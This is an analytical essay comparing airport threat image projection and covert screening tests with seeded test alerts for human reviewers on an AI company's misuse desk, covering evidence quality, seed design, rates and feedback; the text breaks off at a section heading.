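Many airports already use planted tests on their baggage screeners. In threat image projection (TIP), software occasionally adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then records whether the screener notices. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners at one European airport over four years in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025).

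Their records are good evidence that planted images can be used to distinguish better screeners from worse ones, but much weaker evidence that they improve screeners' performance, because the study had no comparison group that worked without planted images.

### From stored picture to retraining

For cabin bags, the software picks a picture from its library at random and merges it with the X-ray of a real bag at a random position. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, studied a system that did this to one bag in 50. Buser and colleagues put the usual rate at 1% to 4%, and the rate at their airport was 2.9%.

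A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and immediately learns whether the software planted it. If so, the screener has to inspect the same bag again without the planted image, in case the bag also contains a real weapon. If not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive. A screener who fails to respond to a planted image in time gets a message about the miss.

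The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) makes much of this compulsory for the systems European airports use. The software must give no indication that a planted image is coming. It must display a message after a hit, a miss or an alarm on a bag with no planted image. After a hit or miss, it must also show the planted image. Screeners log in under their own names, and the system keeps their responses for at least 12 months.

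Each screener's performance must be evaluated every six months, and the results must be shared with the screener and used to plan further training. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) reports that at many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they inspect bags again. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

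Software for screening hold luggage can show an X-ray of an entirely fictional bag, because the screener usually sits somewhere else and can't see the luggage. A seeded test alert is more like this version, since the whole conversation is artificial. Hold systems can also show fictional bags that are harmless. A misuse desk could likewise plant harmless conversations to measure its false-escalation rate alongside its catch rate.

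Officials have hoped that planted tests would bring several benefits. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 23/2008* (European Commission, 2008) says the purpose is to enhance screeners' performance, partly by telling them whether they have responded correctly. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) sets out plans for an early American trial to find out whether projection could measure performance, train screeners and keep them vigilant. A system could succeed at one of these aims and fail at the others.

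### Does a planted test measure the right thing?

Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on planted images with their results in covert tests, to check whether the scores reflect the ability to find real objects. The airport had recruited people to carry guns, knives, mock bombs and other forbidden items through security. The researchers used only the tests in which the item was in a bag that went through the X-ray machine, which left 1,184 tests of 468 screeners.

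Screeners caught 79% of the smuggled items. A screener whose planted-image score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. Given the 79% average, a screener one standard deviation above the mean would catch roughly 85% of smuggled items, and a screener one standard deviation below would catch roughly 72%.

This is the best field evidence that planted tests measure something useful, though it comes from a single airport. A 2017 study by Mitroff's group, which Buser and colleagues cite, found a correlation of 0.31 between the two kinds of score in one set of data and none in another. Buser and colleagues averaged each screener's planted-image results from the six months before and after the covert test, so they did not strictly predict later performance from earlier scores.

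Screeners found a smaller share of the smuggled items than of the planted ones, so a screener who detects 90% of planted images would probably detect fewer than 90% of real threats. One likely reason is that some planted images look unrealistic or are too easy to spot. A desk should likewise use its catch rate on seeded alerts to compare reviewers or months, not to estimate how much real misuse its reviewers catch.

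Catch rates also depended heavily on how difficult the tests were. The airport's quality-control team rated the complexity of each covert test. In the researchers' model, an average screener in the baseline condition (a gun, at one particular checkpoint, on one type of machine) would catch about 82% of the simplest tests, 61% of the middle group and 35% of the most complex. The team reviewed its ratings after each test, so the results may have influenced them. Even so, the figures suggest that the choice of test cases can change a catch rate much more than an ordinary difference in skill between two screeners can.

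Airports mostly judge screeners by their hit rate alone, which has the same weakness as the example desk's catch rate. Hofer and Schwaninger followed 333 cabin-bag screeners for seven months and found that the screeners' alarm rates on ordinary bags ranged from 0% to 19%. Suppose two screeners both find 88% of planted images, but one also stops 2% of other bags and the other stops 19%. An airport that looked only at the hit rate would consider them equally good, but if all the alarms on other bags were mistakes, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 3.2 and 2.1, respectively.

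An airport can't do this calculation properly with cabin bags. The software puts every alarm on a bag without a planted image in one category, even if the screener has found a real gun. Many of these alarms are also correct for more ordinary reasons, such as a bottle that exceeds the limit for liquids. A misuse desk is in a better position to do it, because a second team investigates the cases reviewers escalate and can report which were harmless.

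Cormier and Fobes also foresaw that a recorded decision might not be the screener's own, because screeners sometimes settled difficult alarms with a supervisor. Misuse reviewers who ask a colleague about an ambiguous conversation are doing their job well, but a desk that scores individuals on seeds would need to record when this happens. Otherwise it could mistake a colleague's help for individual skill, or discourage people from asking.

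### Does it train people?

European regulators already accept projection as a form of training. X-ray screeners must normally spend at least six hours in every six months on image-recognition training and testing. Projection on the job can replace those hours if the library holds at least 6,000 images of 1,500 threat articles and the screeners spend at least a third of their working hours on the equipment.

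Planting tests makes sense in theory because real bombs are so rare that a screener could work for years without seeing one, and could forget both what they look like and how to check for them. Cormier and Fobes argued that people retain a skill better when they spread practice over time than when they take a single intensive course, and that they transfer it more easily when they practise where they will use it.

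At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average hit rate on planted images rose over the four years. It was below 90% in the first five half-year periods and higher after that. Screeners may have improved through projection, experience or other training, the airport may have become better at choosing staff, or screeners may have become familiar with the images.

Some familiarity with the planted images seems hard to avoid. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 pictures each, showing every threat item from four angles. The average screener saw 345 planted images in six months. At that rate, someone who worked there for all four years would have seen about 2,760, or roughly five or six pictures of each threat item, ignoring the pictures that the airport replaced (at least 10% a year). After each miss, the screener also saw the planted picture with the message.

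Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin-bag screeners had already worked with the same library for several weeks when the study began. Their hit rates were very high at the start and hardly changed over seven months. Hofer and Schwaninger thought most screeners had reached their ceiling in the weeks before the study. The screeners may have learned quickly, or the library may have been easy, but neither would show that they had become better at finding threats outside it.

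Covert tests could help settle the question. If screeners had also found a growing share of the items smuggled in these tests, familiarity with the library would not explain the increase. But Buser and colleagues' model of the covert tests has no term for time, so it does not show whether they did.

Later papers can make the evidence that projection improves detection look stronger than it is. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) write in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that projection improves threat detection, monitors performance and gives feedback, citing three earlier papers for the whole sentence. One of these, by Hofer and Schwaninger, examined whether screeners' scores were consistent. It had no group that worked without projection, and it counted hits only on planted images.

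The American trial that Cormier and Fobes planned would have come closer. It concerned the CTX 5000, a machine that scanned checked luggage for explosives and raised an alarm on many harmless bags. A screener then decided whether to clear each flagged bag or treat it as suspect. Of the airport systems described here, this is the most like a misuse desk, because an automated detector chose what the screener saw and most of its alarms were false.

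The plan was to test newly trained screeners on a standard set of images, let them work for eight hours without planted images and then for two weeks with them, and test them again on a second set. A follow-up of up to two months would use a lower rate of planted images. With both tests held away from the luggage line, every screener would see the same images in a given test.

But the plan had no group of screeners who went without projection for the two weeks, so any improvement could come from ordinary experience with a new machine. To meet the minimum standard for success, screeners had to do about as well in the second test as in the first. Without a comparison group, that result could not show whether projection had preserved their skills or whether those skills would have lasted two weeks anyway. Cormier and Fobes warned that they might be unable to separate the effects of learning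 from those of motivation.

A misuse desk could use the same design and add the missing group. Half of the new reviewers would get seeds with feedback during their first weeks, and the other half would not. Both halves would then judge the same set of past flags, none of which had been used as seeds. This would require far fewer real cases than waiting for misuse to appear in the live queue. It would measure what reviewers had learned, but not how alert they are during routine work.

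### Does it keep them vigilant?

Cormier and Fobes expected screeners to become reluctant to call a bag suspicious, partly because false alarms can have unpleasant consequences. They hoped planted images would counteract this reluctance. The laboratory experiments support that hope, at least while the planting continues.

Planting tests at a given rate also makes a bigger difference at an airport than on a misuse desk. Passengers' bags almost never contain real bombs, so projecting threat images at the European airport raised the share of bags that seemed to contain a threat from nearly zero to 2.9%. On the example desk, 0.9% of flags are already real, so adding 101 seeds would only double the share of flags that are either real or planted.

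Projection does not seem to prevent performance from falling over time. CASRA (2018), a research centre for aviation security, describes a study of checkpoint screeners' responses to planted images. When the workload was high, performance fell after ten minutes, so a desk can't assume that seeded alerts will make breaks unnecessary. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether performance would have fallen more steeply without the planted images.

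The immediate message may also mislead screeners. Buser and colleagues cite Schwaninger's warning that screeners who only ever see threats as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains none. The message means only that the suspicious object is not a test, which should make it more worrying.

A misuse desk should have less trouble with this. The cautious reviewer in the earlier example escalates 54 real cases and 122 harmless ones, so an escalated flag that turns out not to be a seed has a 54 in 176 chance, or about 31%, of being real. A reviewer who hears about those real cases has a reason to take the next flag seriously. Airport screeners almost never get such confirmation, and a reviewer who never hears what happened to escalated cases would be in much the same position.

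To find out whether projection makes screeners more likely to catch real items, an airport would have to switch it off for a random half of its screeners and run covert tests on all of them. Suppose projection raises the share of smuggled items they catch from 79% to 85%. The airport would need about 640 covert tests in each half, or 1,280 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Buser and colleagues had 1,184 from four years. The airport would also have to accept that half its screeners might be less alert for the whole trial, and regulators might not allow the trial.

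A misuse desk that does not yet use seeded test alerts could more easily compare reviewers with and without them, if it does so before giving them to everyone. Once seeding is routine, the manager will find it harder to justify stopping it for an experiment.

### The American covert tests of 2015

In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The testers, known as Red Teams, were checking screeners from the department's Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The figure came from officials briefed on the results. Government officials confirmed it to CNN while the department was still writing its own report, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA screeners failed to detect banned explosives, weapons at multiple airports*. Officials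 would not say exactly when the tests took place (Fortune, 2015).

A failure rate of 67 in 70 is about 96%. If the 70 tests were a fair sample, the underlying failure rate would be between about 88% and 99%, which is too high to explain by bad luck. They may not have been a fair sample, because the testers were trying to beat the system and could choose how.

The TSA already used threat image projection, so the result suggests that planting images is not enough to make a checkpoint secure. The tests included no checkpoint without projection for comparison, so the result does not show that projection failed to help. The TSA might have done just as badly without it, or slightly worse.

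Not every failure involved an X-ray, either. In one case described by ABC News, a tester set off a metal detector, and the officer who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. Practice with planted X-ray images would not have prevented that. The news reports do not give the number of failures, out of the 67, that happened at the X-ray screen, or any planted-image scores for the screeners involved.

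The official account gives fewer numbers. Roth, the department's inspector general, testified to a Senate subcommittee that September (Roth 2015, *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*). 50SKYSHADES quotes him on covert tests at eight airports, in which he found human, technological and procedural failures. According to Techdirt's *TSA*, he called the results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent across every airport tested. The testers had no special knowledge or training, so unusually clever smuggling is a less likely explanation for the results. It is unclear whether this was the round with 67 failures, since ABC News wrote of dozens of airports and Roth of eight.

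In the European covert tests, screeners at an airport that also used projection caught 79% of the items, almost the opposite of the American result. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Buser and colleagues counted only items in X-rayed bags, whereas the American figure covers the whole checkpoint. The American tests may also have been harder. But both places used projection, so something else must explain much of the difference.

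Later American results were also poor. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, report that screeners, their equipment or their procedures failed more than half the time. When the reporters asked whether the failure rate was 80%, a source familiar with the classified report said they were "in the ballpark". A rate of about 80% might be an improvement on 96%, but the figure is a reporter's guess supported only by an unnamed source, and nobody has published enough detail to show that the two rounds were equally difficult.

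Even a confirmed improvement would be weak evidence that projection works, because projection was in use both before and after, and the department had meanwhile ordered more training for all TSA screeners and supervisors.

### When nobody can use the results

The TSA did not have the records it needed to compare its covert tests with its planted-image scores, a comparison Buser and colleagues were able to make. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that airports' reports of the scores were incomplete in every fiscal year from 2009 to 2014. According to the auditors, quoted in HSToday, this was because some software was incompatible and the system could not upload results automatically.

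GAO (2016) recommended that airports submit complete results, by hand if necessary, and that the TSA analyse them nationally. The TSA agreed, and GAO has since marked the recommendation on complete submission as implemented. But for at least six years, screeners had been responding to planted images while the TSA could make only limited use of their responses. The projection was not necessarily useless, because each screener still got an immediate message, but the TSA was losing much of the measurement benefit, which is the best supported of the three benefits.

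The TSA's own covert tests had problems too. GAO auditors later reviewed the tests that two TSA offices ran from fiscal year 2016 to March 2018, and observed 26 of them. According to Defense Daily, the auditors judged that one office produced good results but the other could not ensure the quality of its results. The first office had submitted nine security vulnerabilities for correction since 2015, and by September 2018 the agency had resolved none of them through its official process.

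A misuse desk runs the same risk on a smaller scale. Planted tests can reveal that reviewers keep missing a certain kind of fraud, but the finding is of little use unless someone has the authority and time to change the training, the policy or the detector. The desk should decide who that is before it starts planting tests.

### Testing the whole chain as well as the reviewer

Buser and colleagues advise airports not to replace covert tests with planted X-ray images. A covert test can involve the metal detector, pat-down and hand search, while a planted image tests only the person at the X-ray screen. They also argue that frequent covert tests lead screeners to expect real threats, which may offset the false reassurance of a "not a test" message.

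For an AI company, the equivalent of a covert test is having someone open an ordinary account and act like a user planning something harmful. The detector has to flag the conversation, the flag has to reach the queue, and a reviewer has to escalate it. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's parental alerts this way, but a company testing itself could also trace the conversation through its own logs to see which step failed.

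Seeds are placed directly in the queue, so they can't be used to measure how much misuse the detector misses. Covert accounts can, but covert tests accumulate too slowly to score individual reviewers. Screeners at the European airport had an average of only 2.5 covert tests each in four years, compared with more than 1,000 planted images. A desk that used both methods could check whether reviewers who do well on seeds also catch the covert cases that reach them. This would repeat Buser and colleagues' comparison with the company's own reviewers, although the company would probably need to pool several years of results.

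### Planted tests in written material

Some employers test their staff with simulated phishing emails, harmless imitations of messages that try to steal a password. The employer records who clicks the link and who reports the message. These tests resemble seeded alerts more closely than X-ray tests do in that people have to interpret what someone has written.

Employees in a phishing exercise, however, are in a very different situation from reviewers. They read email to get other work done and are not asked to classify each message as safe or dangerous. Someone who does not click may have spotted the trick, or may never have opened the email. A reviewer has to record a decision on every flag, already knows that a detector found it suspicious, and is not being tempted to click a link. A lower click rate after a phishing exercise would therefore be poor evidence that seeded alerts make reviewers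 more alert. The share of employees who report the message is closer to a catch rate, but it also depends on whether they know how to report it and think reporting is worth the trouble.

Data labellers and content moderators offer a comparison, since they do classify material all day. A manager can mix in items that have answers experts already agree on, and use them to score each worker's accuracy. As with projection, a good score would not show that the test items had made the worker more attentive.

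## Making the test alerts and setting their rate

A seeded alert is only useful if the reviewer treats it like any other flag. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, has come close to this with physical evidence. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the centre first studied how real evidence reaches each section, from toxicology to audio and video. Its quality division then made samples with known answers and submitted 973 of them as ordinary casework between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and identified only 51 as tests, though they may have suspected others without saying so.

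Analysts usually know when they are taking a proficiency test. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, such tests differ from casework in packaging, paperwork and distribution, and the results may make analysts look more accurate than they are.

A misuse desk can follow much the same procedure as the Houston laboratory. Someone outside the review team chooses the kinds of misuse, writes or adapts the conversations and has experts agree on the answers. That person then puts the conversations into the queue and withdraws them before anyone contacts the police.

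### Choosing the kinds of misuse

Seeds mainly help reviewers find misuse that resembles the seeds, which is a reason to cover many categories. But a rare category needs many seeds before it stops being rare in the queue. On the example desk, a category with 5 of the 90 real cases makes up about 0.05% of flags. If the manager plants 436 seeds in proportion to real misuse, about 24 will be in that category, raising its share of the queue to only 0.3%. Giving it 100 of the seeds would raise its share to 1%. Doing the same for ten such categories would take more than 1,000 seeds.

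There is also a case for concentrating test alerts on the rarest severe category. Five real cases per million conversations are too few to measure any reviewer's catch rate, so without test alerts the manager would know almost nothing about how well reviewers handle that category.

Becker and colleagues doubt that frequent probes could cover every kind of threat in baggage screening. They suggest that varied examples of a broad class, such as weapons, might help people find anything in that class, but they did not test this. Until someone does, it is safer to include a few test alerts for every category and use the rest where a miss would do the most harm.

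### Real cases or invented ones

Past misuse cases that investigators have confirmed make realistic seeds. They contain the digressions, spelling mistakes and changes of mind that people tend to leave out when they invent a case, and the correct answer is already known. But because somebody caught all of these cases, a collection built only from them will lack the kinds of misuse that reviewers usually dismiss. The manager should therefore also look for missed cases, for instance by having a second person reread dismissed flags.

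Real cases also raise a privacy problem that deleting names does not solve, because a conversation that mentions a divorce, a job and a small town can still identify someone. Reusing the conversation shows the user's words to more employees, for a purpose the user probably never expected. A reviewer who handled the original case may also remember it.

Invented conversations avoid these problems and can cover misuse that reviewers have never seen. But they are often too tidy. The user states the plan early and stays on the subject, and the writing sounds like last week's seed. A reasonable compromise is to keep the outline of a real case, including how late the evidence appears, and replace the person, place, events and wording.

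Neither kind of seed should contain working instructions for doing harm. Most judgements about misuse depend on what the user wants and why, and a seed can show that without the technical details. When a judgement depends on the technical content, specialists with restricted access should write and review the seeds.

### How hard a seed should be

Schwaninger, Bolfing and colleagues (2008), in *The Impact of Image Based Factors and Training on Threat Detection Performance*, examined what makes a planted X-ray image difficult. They analysed 16,329 planted images from a European airport with about 700 screeners. They then ran a controlled test in which 200 screeners at five sites judged 1,024 bags, each once with a threat and once without.

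In both studies, the type of threat, the angle at which it appeared, and how much other objects overlapped it all mattered a great deal. In the controlled test, the difficulty of the threat and its angle had a correlation of 0.70 with screeners' sensitivity, and overlap had a correlation of 0.58. Clutter and bag size had correlations below 0.1. The amount of computer-based training a screener had done also mattered (0.63), and it helped most with threats that novices find hard, such as homemade bombs.

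In a conversation, the nearest equivalents are probably how plainly the user states their aim and how much harmless material surrounds it. The length of a conversation may matter more than the size of a bag did, because a reviewer has to scroll, whereas a screener sees the whole bag at once.

An easy seed tests whether the reviewer read the conversation. If they miss an explicit threat, the manager can be fairly sure something went wrong. A borderline seed tests judgement, which is closer to what the desk needs, but a miss may only mean that the reviewer disagrees with the experts.

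Too many easy seeds would make the desk look better at catching misuse than it is. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out planted images in simple bags, where a terrorist would be unlikely to hide anything, screeners' detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower. Even so, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* recommends keeping some threats among loose items in trays, because screeners might otherwise stop paying attention to trays. A desk should likewise keep some short and obvious seeds, and report the catch rates for easy and hard seeds separately.

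People who write seeds are poor judges of how hard they are to catch, so someone else should try them first. Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown (2013), in *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning*, had ten people look for 40 objects in an X-ray image and rate how easily they could detect each one. The researchers then used ten objects that were neither obvious nor almost invisible. A desk could ask people from another team to judge new seeds, and record how many people catch each one.

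### Harmless look-alikes and agreed answers

If every seed contains misuse, a reviewer can get a perfect score by escalating everything. The desk therefore also needs harmless look-alikes, conversations that resemble misuse but have an innocent explanation. Including them also means that a reviewer who recognises a seed still doesn't know whether it contains misuse.

The manager can pair misuse seeds with harmless look-alikes, as Schwaninger and colleagues did by using each bag with and without a threat. The two versions would have the same user, subject and style, and differ only in the messages that reveal the purpose. They should go to different reviewers, since anyone who saw both would realize they were tests. If a team escalates both versions equally often, its reviewers are reacting to the subject rather than the evidence.

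Look-alikes are harder to judge than most harmless flags, so reviewers will probably escalate a larger share of them. The false-escalation rate on look-alikes is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in the ordinary queue.

Two or three policy experts should judge each seed separately, without knowing the author's intended answer. They should also mark the messages the decision depends on and say which actions count as correct, because reviewers may be able to request a more detailed review as well as escalate or dismiss. If the experts disagree, the conversation is better used for training discussion than for scoring, because a score would measure whether the reviewer sides with the majority.

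Answers can go out of date. After a change like OpenAI's new criteria for police referrals, experts need to judge the existing seeds again.

### What gives a seed away

Software that projects threats into X-rays often makes visible mistakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 screeners rated 600 planted images from their own airport. They judged that 24% contained an artifact, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to everything around it. They judged that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. About a third of the images had at least one of these faults. The rate was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats in baggage.

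Riz à Porta and colleagues then tested whether these faults made threats easier to find. They showed 83 other screeners the images along with harmless ones. Threats that were badly aligned with their surroundings were easier to detect. The researchers estimated from their model that, without the misalignment, screeners would have missed about 6.5 percentage points more of the affected images. Only about one image in six had this fault, so the overall miss rate would have risen by 1.1 points, from 11.7% to 12.8%. Threats that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find.

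The researchers suggest that a screener notices an odd angle before knowing what the object is. The screener can see that a bomb passes through a shoe only after noticing the bomb. The same distinction probably applies to text. A strange account date is visible before the reviewer starts reading and may prompt a more careful reading. Stilted wording in the decisive message comes too late to help the reviewer find that message, although it may still influence the decision.

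The effect was small at the airport but could be larger at a misuse desk, because only some of the planted X-rays had faults, whereas a fault in how the desk creates seeds could mark every seed.

| Possible giveaway | How it arises | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Account age | The desk creates accounts just before using them | Create accounts of varied ages in advance |
| History | The account contains only the suspicious conversation | Add ordinary conversations before and after it |
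| Writing style | One person or model writes all the seeds | Use several authors and adapt real cases |
| Timing | Seeds arrive in batches, at fixed intervals or at odd hours for the user's country | Draw arrival times at random from those of real flags |
| Detector information | The score, label or highlighted passage is missing or always the same | Run the conversation through the detector first |

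Asking reviewers whether a seed looks realistic will not reveal every problem. The screeners rated only 14% of images as artificial in general, but found artifacts in 24% when asked about particular faults. They could report only what they consciously noticed, and few had seen a real bomb in an X-ray. Checkers should therefore work from a list like the one above, and the desk should also run a blind test.

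For the blind test, the manager could mix 50 misuse seeds with 50 real cases of the same kinds and ask a reviewer to say which are artificial. The real cases have to involve misuse too, or the reviewer could pick out the seeds because they are more serious. A reviewer who guessed would get about 50 answers right, and would get more than 60 right only about 2% of the time. But a reviewer who recognised ten seeds with certainty and guessed the rest would average only 55, so a score near 50 doesn't guarantee that the seeds are convincing. Reviewers should therefore also say how sure they are of each answer and what gave the seed away. Those who take the test should not get the same seeds again in their own queues.

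### Entry at the detector or at the queue

The manager can place a finished seed directly in the reviewer's queue or enter it as an ordinary conversation and let the detector flag it. A Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) press release describes the second approach, in which test material entered the laboratory's normal workflow so that analysts in five sections could not tell it from real casework.

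Entering seeds at the detector tests more of the system and gives each seed a genuine score, label and place in the queue. But the detector will miss some of them. If it catches 90%, as it does with real misuse on the example desk, the manager has to enter about 484 seeds to get 436 into the queue. The manager also can't control when they arrive. Entering seeds directly into the queue gives the manager that control, which makes it easier to compare reviewers or times of day, but someone has to supply all the surrounding information.

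The desk can get most of both advantages by running each conversation through the detector in advance, saving the resulting flag and releasing it later with updated dates. This also lets experts check the complete flag before a reviewer sees it, which is impossible when airport software adds a threat to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag on the spot.

The manager should never add an invented message to a real user's conversation, though that would be the closest equivalent of projecting an image of a bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A mistake could lead the company to ban an innocent person or report them to the police. All seeds should come from artificial accounts, and the company should keep the seeds out of its usage statistics, public reports and the detector's training data.

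### The rate

Suppose the manager wants a share t of the queue to look like real misuse. If the queue has N flags, of which R are real, the number of misuse seeds needed is

s = (tN − R) / (1 − t)

On the example desk, N is 10,089 and R is 90. To reach 5%, the manager needs (504.45 − 90)/0.95, or about 436 seeds. A manager won't know R exactly, but the number of seeds doesn't depend much on it. If there were 45 real cases, the desk would need about 484 seeds.

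The table shows the extra reading at several rates, first with misuse seeds alone and then with one harmless look-alike per seed. The second version needs slightly more misuse seeds because the look-alikes dilute the queue. The last two columns apply to the cautious reviewer from the earlier examples (d′ = 2.5, c = 1) and assume the reviewer can't recognise seeds and fully adjusts to how common misuse seems.

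| Share that seems real | Misuse seeds | Extra reading | Extra reading with equal numbers of look-alikes | Real cases caught, of 90 | False escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 54 | 122 |
| 2% | 114 | 1% | 2% | 65 | 272 |
| 5% | 436 | 4% | 9% | 75 | 613 |
| 10% | 1,021 | 10% | 23% | 81 | 1,066 |

As before, the expected catches are probably optimistic, but they show diminishing returns from adding seeds. The first 436 seeds bring about 21 more catches, with about 24 false escalations per extra catch. The next 585 bring only six more, with about 77 false escalations per extra catch.

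A desk already working at full capacity has even less reason to raise its seed rate to 10%, because each seed takes the place of a flag, which then goes unread. About four real cases would go unread with 436 seeds, and about nine with 1,021. The reviewer would catch about 72 real cases at the lower rate and 73 at the higher one, so more than doubling the number of seeds would make almost no difference to the number caught.

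The probes in Becker's first experiment raised the share of displays with targets two and a half times, from 10% to 25%, and added 20% to the work. Going from 0.9% to 5% is a more than fivefold increase, and the logarithmic pattern in the airport phone game suggests that proportional increases are what matter. But the reviewers would still see 19 harmless flags for every one that seemed real, while Becker's students saw three target-free displays for every one with a target. No experiment shows how much seeds help when targets remain that rare.

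A desk that wants to find out whether seeds raise the catch rate, and not only to measure its reviewers, could sensibly try 5% first. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, attributes the benefit of short bursts of frequent targets to a change in how often people expect targets to appear. A trial at a rate too low to change those expectations might therefore find no benefit even if a higher rate would work.

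Seeds should arrive at random, so that a reviewer who has just seen one can't assume the next won't come soon. At the 5% level, without look-alikes, about one item in 24 is a seed. Someone who reads 50 items a day would see two seeds a day on average, and none on about 12% of days.

Writing the seeds may take longer than reading them. At an hour each, writing 436 seeds would take one person about 11 weeks. But if ten reviewers share the queue equally, each sees only about 44 seeds, so the desk could show the same 44 conversations to all of them. Reviewers who discuss difficult cases would soon notice the repetition, so the desk would need to vary the details and spread the copies over several weeks.

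### Practice sets for new reviewers

Managers may also want to use seeds in training, where they can make misuse as common as they like. Madhavan and colleagues tested how people who train with frequent targets perform when targets become rarer. Students practised finding metal tools and sharp glass in X-rays of bags, with targets in 100%, 50% or 20% of the bags, depending on their group. Everyone then searched 100 more bags, 20% of which contained a target.

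When the later targets were the same objects as in practice, the groups did not differ significantly in sensitivity or criterion. In the next two experiments, the later targets were new objects of the same two types. In one, every group got 400 practice bags, so some groups saw many more targets than others. In the other, every group got 100 practice targets, however many bags that took.

| Practice bags with a target | Hits, after 400 practice bags | False reports, after 400 practice bags | Hits, after 100 practice targets | False reports, after 100 practice targets |
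|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72% | 42% | 69% | 33% |
| 50% | 56% | 19% | 59% | 20% |
| 20% | 48% | 17% | 61% | 16% |

After 400 bags, students who had practised only on bags with targets found more of the new targets, but they made far more false reports, and their sensitivity was no better than the other groups'. When every group had seen 100 targets, the hit rates no longer differed significantly, but the targets-only group still made the most false reports. Madhavan and colleagues concluded that the number of targets people see in training matters more than how common they are.

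The experiments had only about a dozen students in each group, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. They still give good reason not to train reviewers only on terrible cases. A set with equal numbers of misuse cases and look-alikes would give new reviewers many examples without teaching them to escalate everything. That set would not prepare them for how rare misuse is in the real queue, so they should finish with a practice queue in which most flags are harmless. Even the lowest rate in these experiments was more than 20 times that of the example desk.

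### Withdrawing seeds and limiting the harm

Each seed needs a hidden identifier that the software checks as soon as the reviewer records a decision. If the reviewer escalates the seed, the software should save the decision and stop the case before it reaches the investigators, who would waste time on it, or triggers a report to an outside body.

A single software check is not enough, because people sometimes act outside the system. An alarmed reviewer might phone a senior colleague, who might then call the police. Everyone with authority to contact the police should be able to check at any hour whether a case is a seed, and should have to do so before calling. At least two people should hold the list of seeds, so that the check still works when one of them is away. The check has to take seconds, so that it doesn't delay the response to a real emergency. If nobody can confirm that a case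 is a test, the company should treat it as real.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A reviewer who knows about the seeds may dismiss a real plan for an attack as a test because it seems too blatant to be real. The desk needs a firm rule that suspecting a test is never a reason to dismiss a flag. Reviewers could tick a box if they think a flag is a seed, but only after recording their decision. Ticks on real cases would show the manager how often reviewers suspect that a real case is a test. A second person should immediately reread any flag that a reviewer dismissed and marked as a suspected seed.

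Seeds also make real flags wait longer to be read. If a flag takes ten minutes to read, 436 seeds add about 73 hours of work, and the delay will be worst when the queue is already long. The software can pause seeding when urgent flags build up, but it should not pause every time, because reviewers would learn that nothing in a busy week is a test. The manager would also have no measurements from the weeks when reviewers are most likely to miss things.

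Reviewers already read distressing material, and seeds about violence or abuse add to it. A seed needs only enough detail for the reviewer to decide. The desk can also limit how many severe seeds one person gets in a day and excuse anyone who has recently dealt with a traumatic real case. No desk should produce sexual images of children as test material, which would be a serious crime in most countries.

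## Telling reviewers about the tests and their results

Telling reviewers whether they judged a seed correctly may make them catch more misuse or less, depending on which decisions the feedback covers. If a desk could tell reviewers whether every decision was right, they would mostly learn that misuse is rare, and would demand more evidence before escalating. If they hear only about seeds that show misuse, they will think misuse is more common than it is.

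### Which mistakes reviewers hear about

The cautious reviewer on the example desk (d′ = 2.5, c = 1) misses 36 of the 90 real cases and escalates 122 harmless flags. If someone told this reviewer whether each of the 10,089 decisions was right, about 98% of the messages would confirm a correct dismissal, and 122 of the 158 messages reporting an error would be about escalating something harmless.

No desk can do this, because nobody knows the right answer for most dismissed flags. Reviewers usually hear only about the cases they escalate, which another team investigates. That feedback is even more one-sided, since it covers every false escalation and no misses. Seeds can supply the missing feedback on misses. The table assumes 461 misuse seeds. If the desk also planted 461 harmless look-alikes, 5% of the queue would look like real misuse.

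| Decisions the reviewer hears about | Misses reported | False escalations reported |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions on ordinary flags | 36 | 122 |
| Escalated flags only | 0 | 122 |
| Misuse seeds only | 185 | 0 |
| Escalated flags and misuse seeds | 185 | 122 |

Feedback on the look-alikes would add an unknown number of false escalations.

The balance matters if people try to make equal numbers of misses and false escalations, as Schwark and colleagues propose in *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search*. If every ordinary decision were marked, the cautious reviewer would raise c to about 1.34, make about 48 mistakes of each kind and catch only 42 real cases instead of 54. A reviewer who heard only about equal numbers of misuse seeds and look-alikes would settle at c = 0 and catch about 80, but make about 1,056 false escalations. This assumes that look-alikes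 are no harder to judge than other harmless flags. Reviewers are unlikely to follow the rule exactly, but it shows which way each kind of feedback would push them.

### Feedback across 62 comparisons

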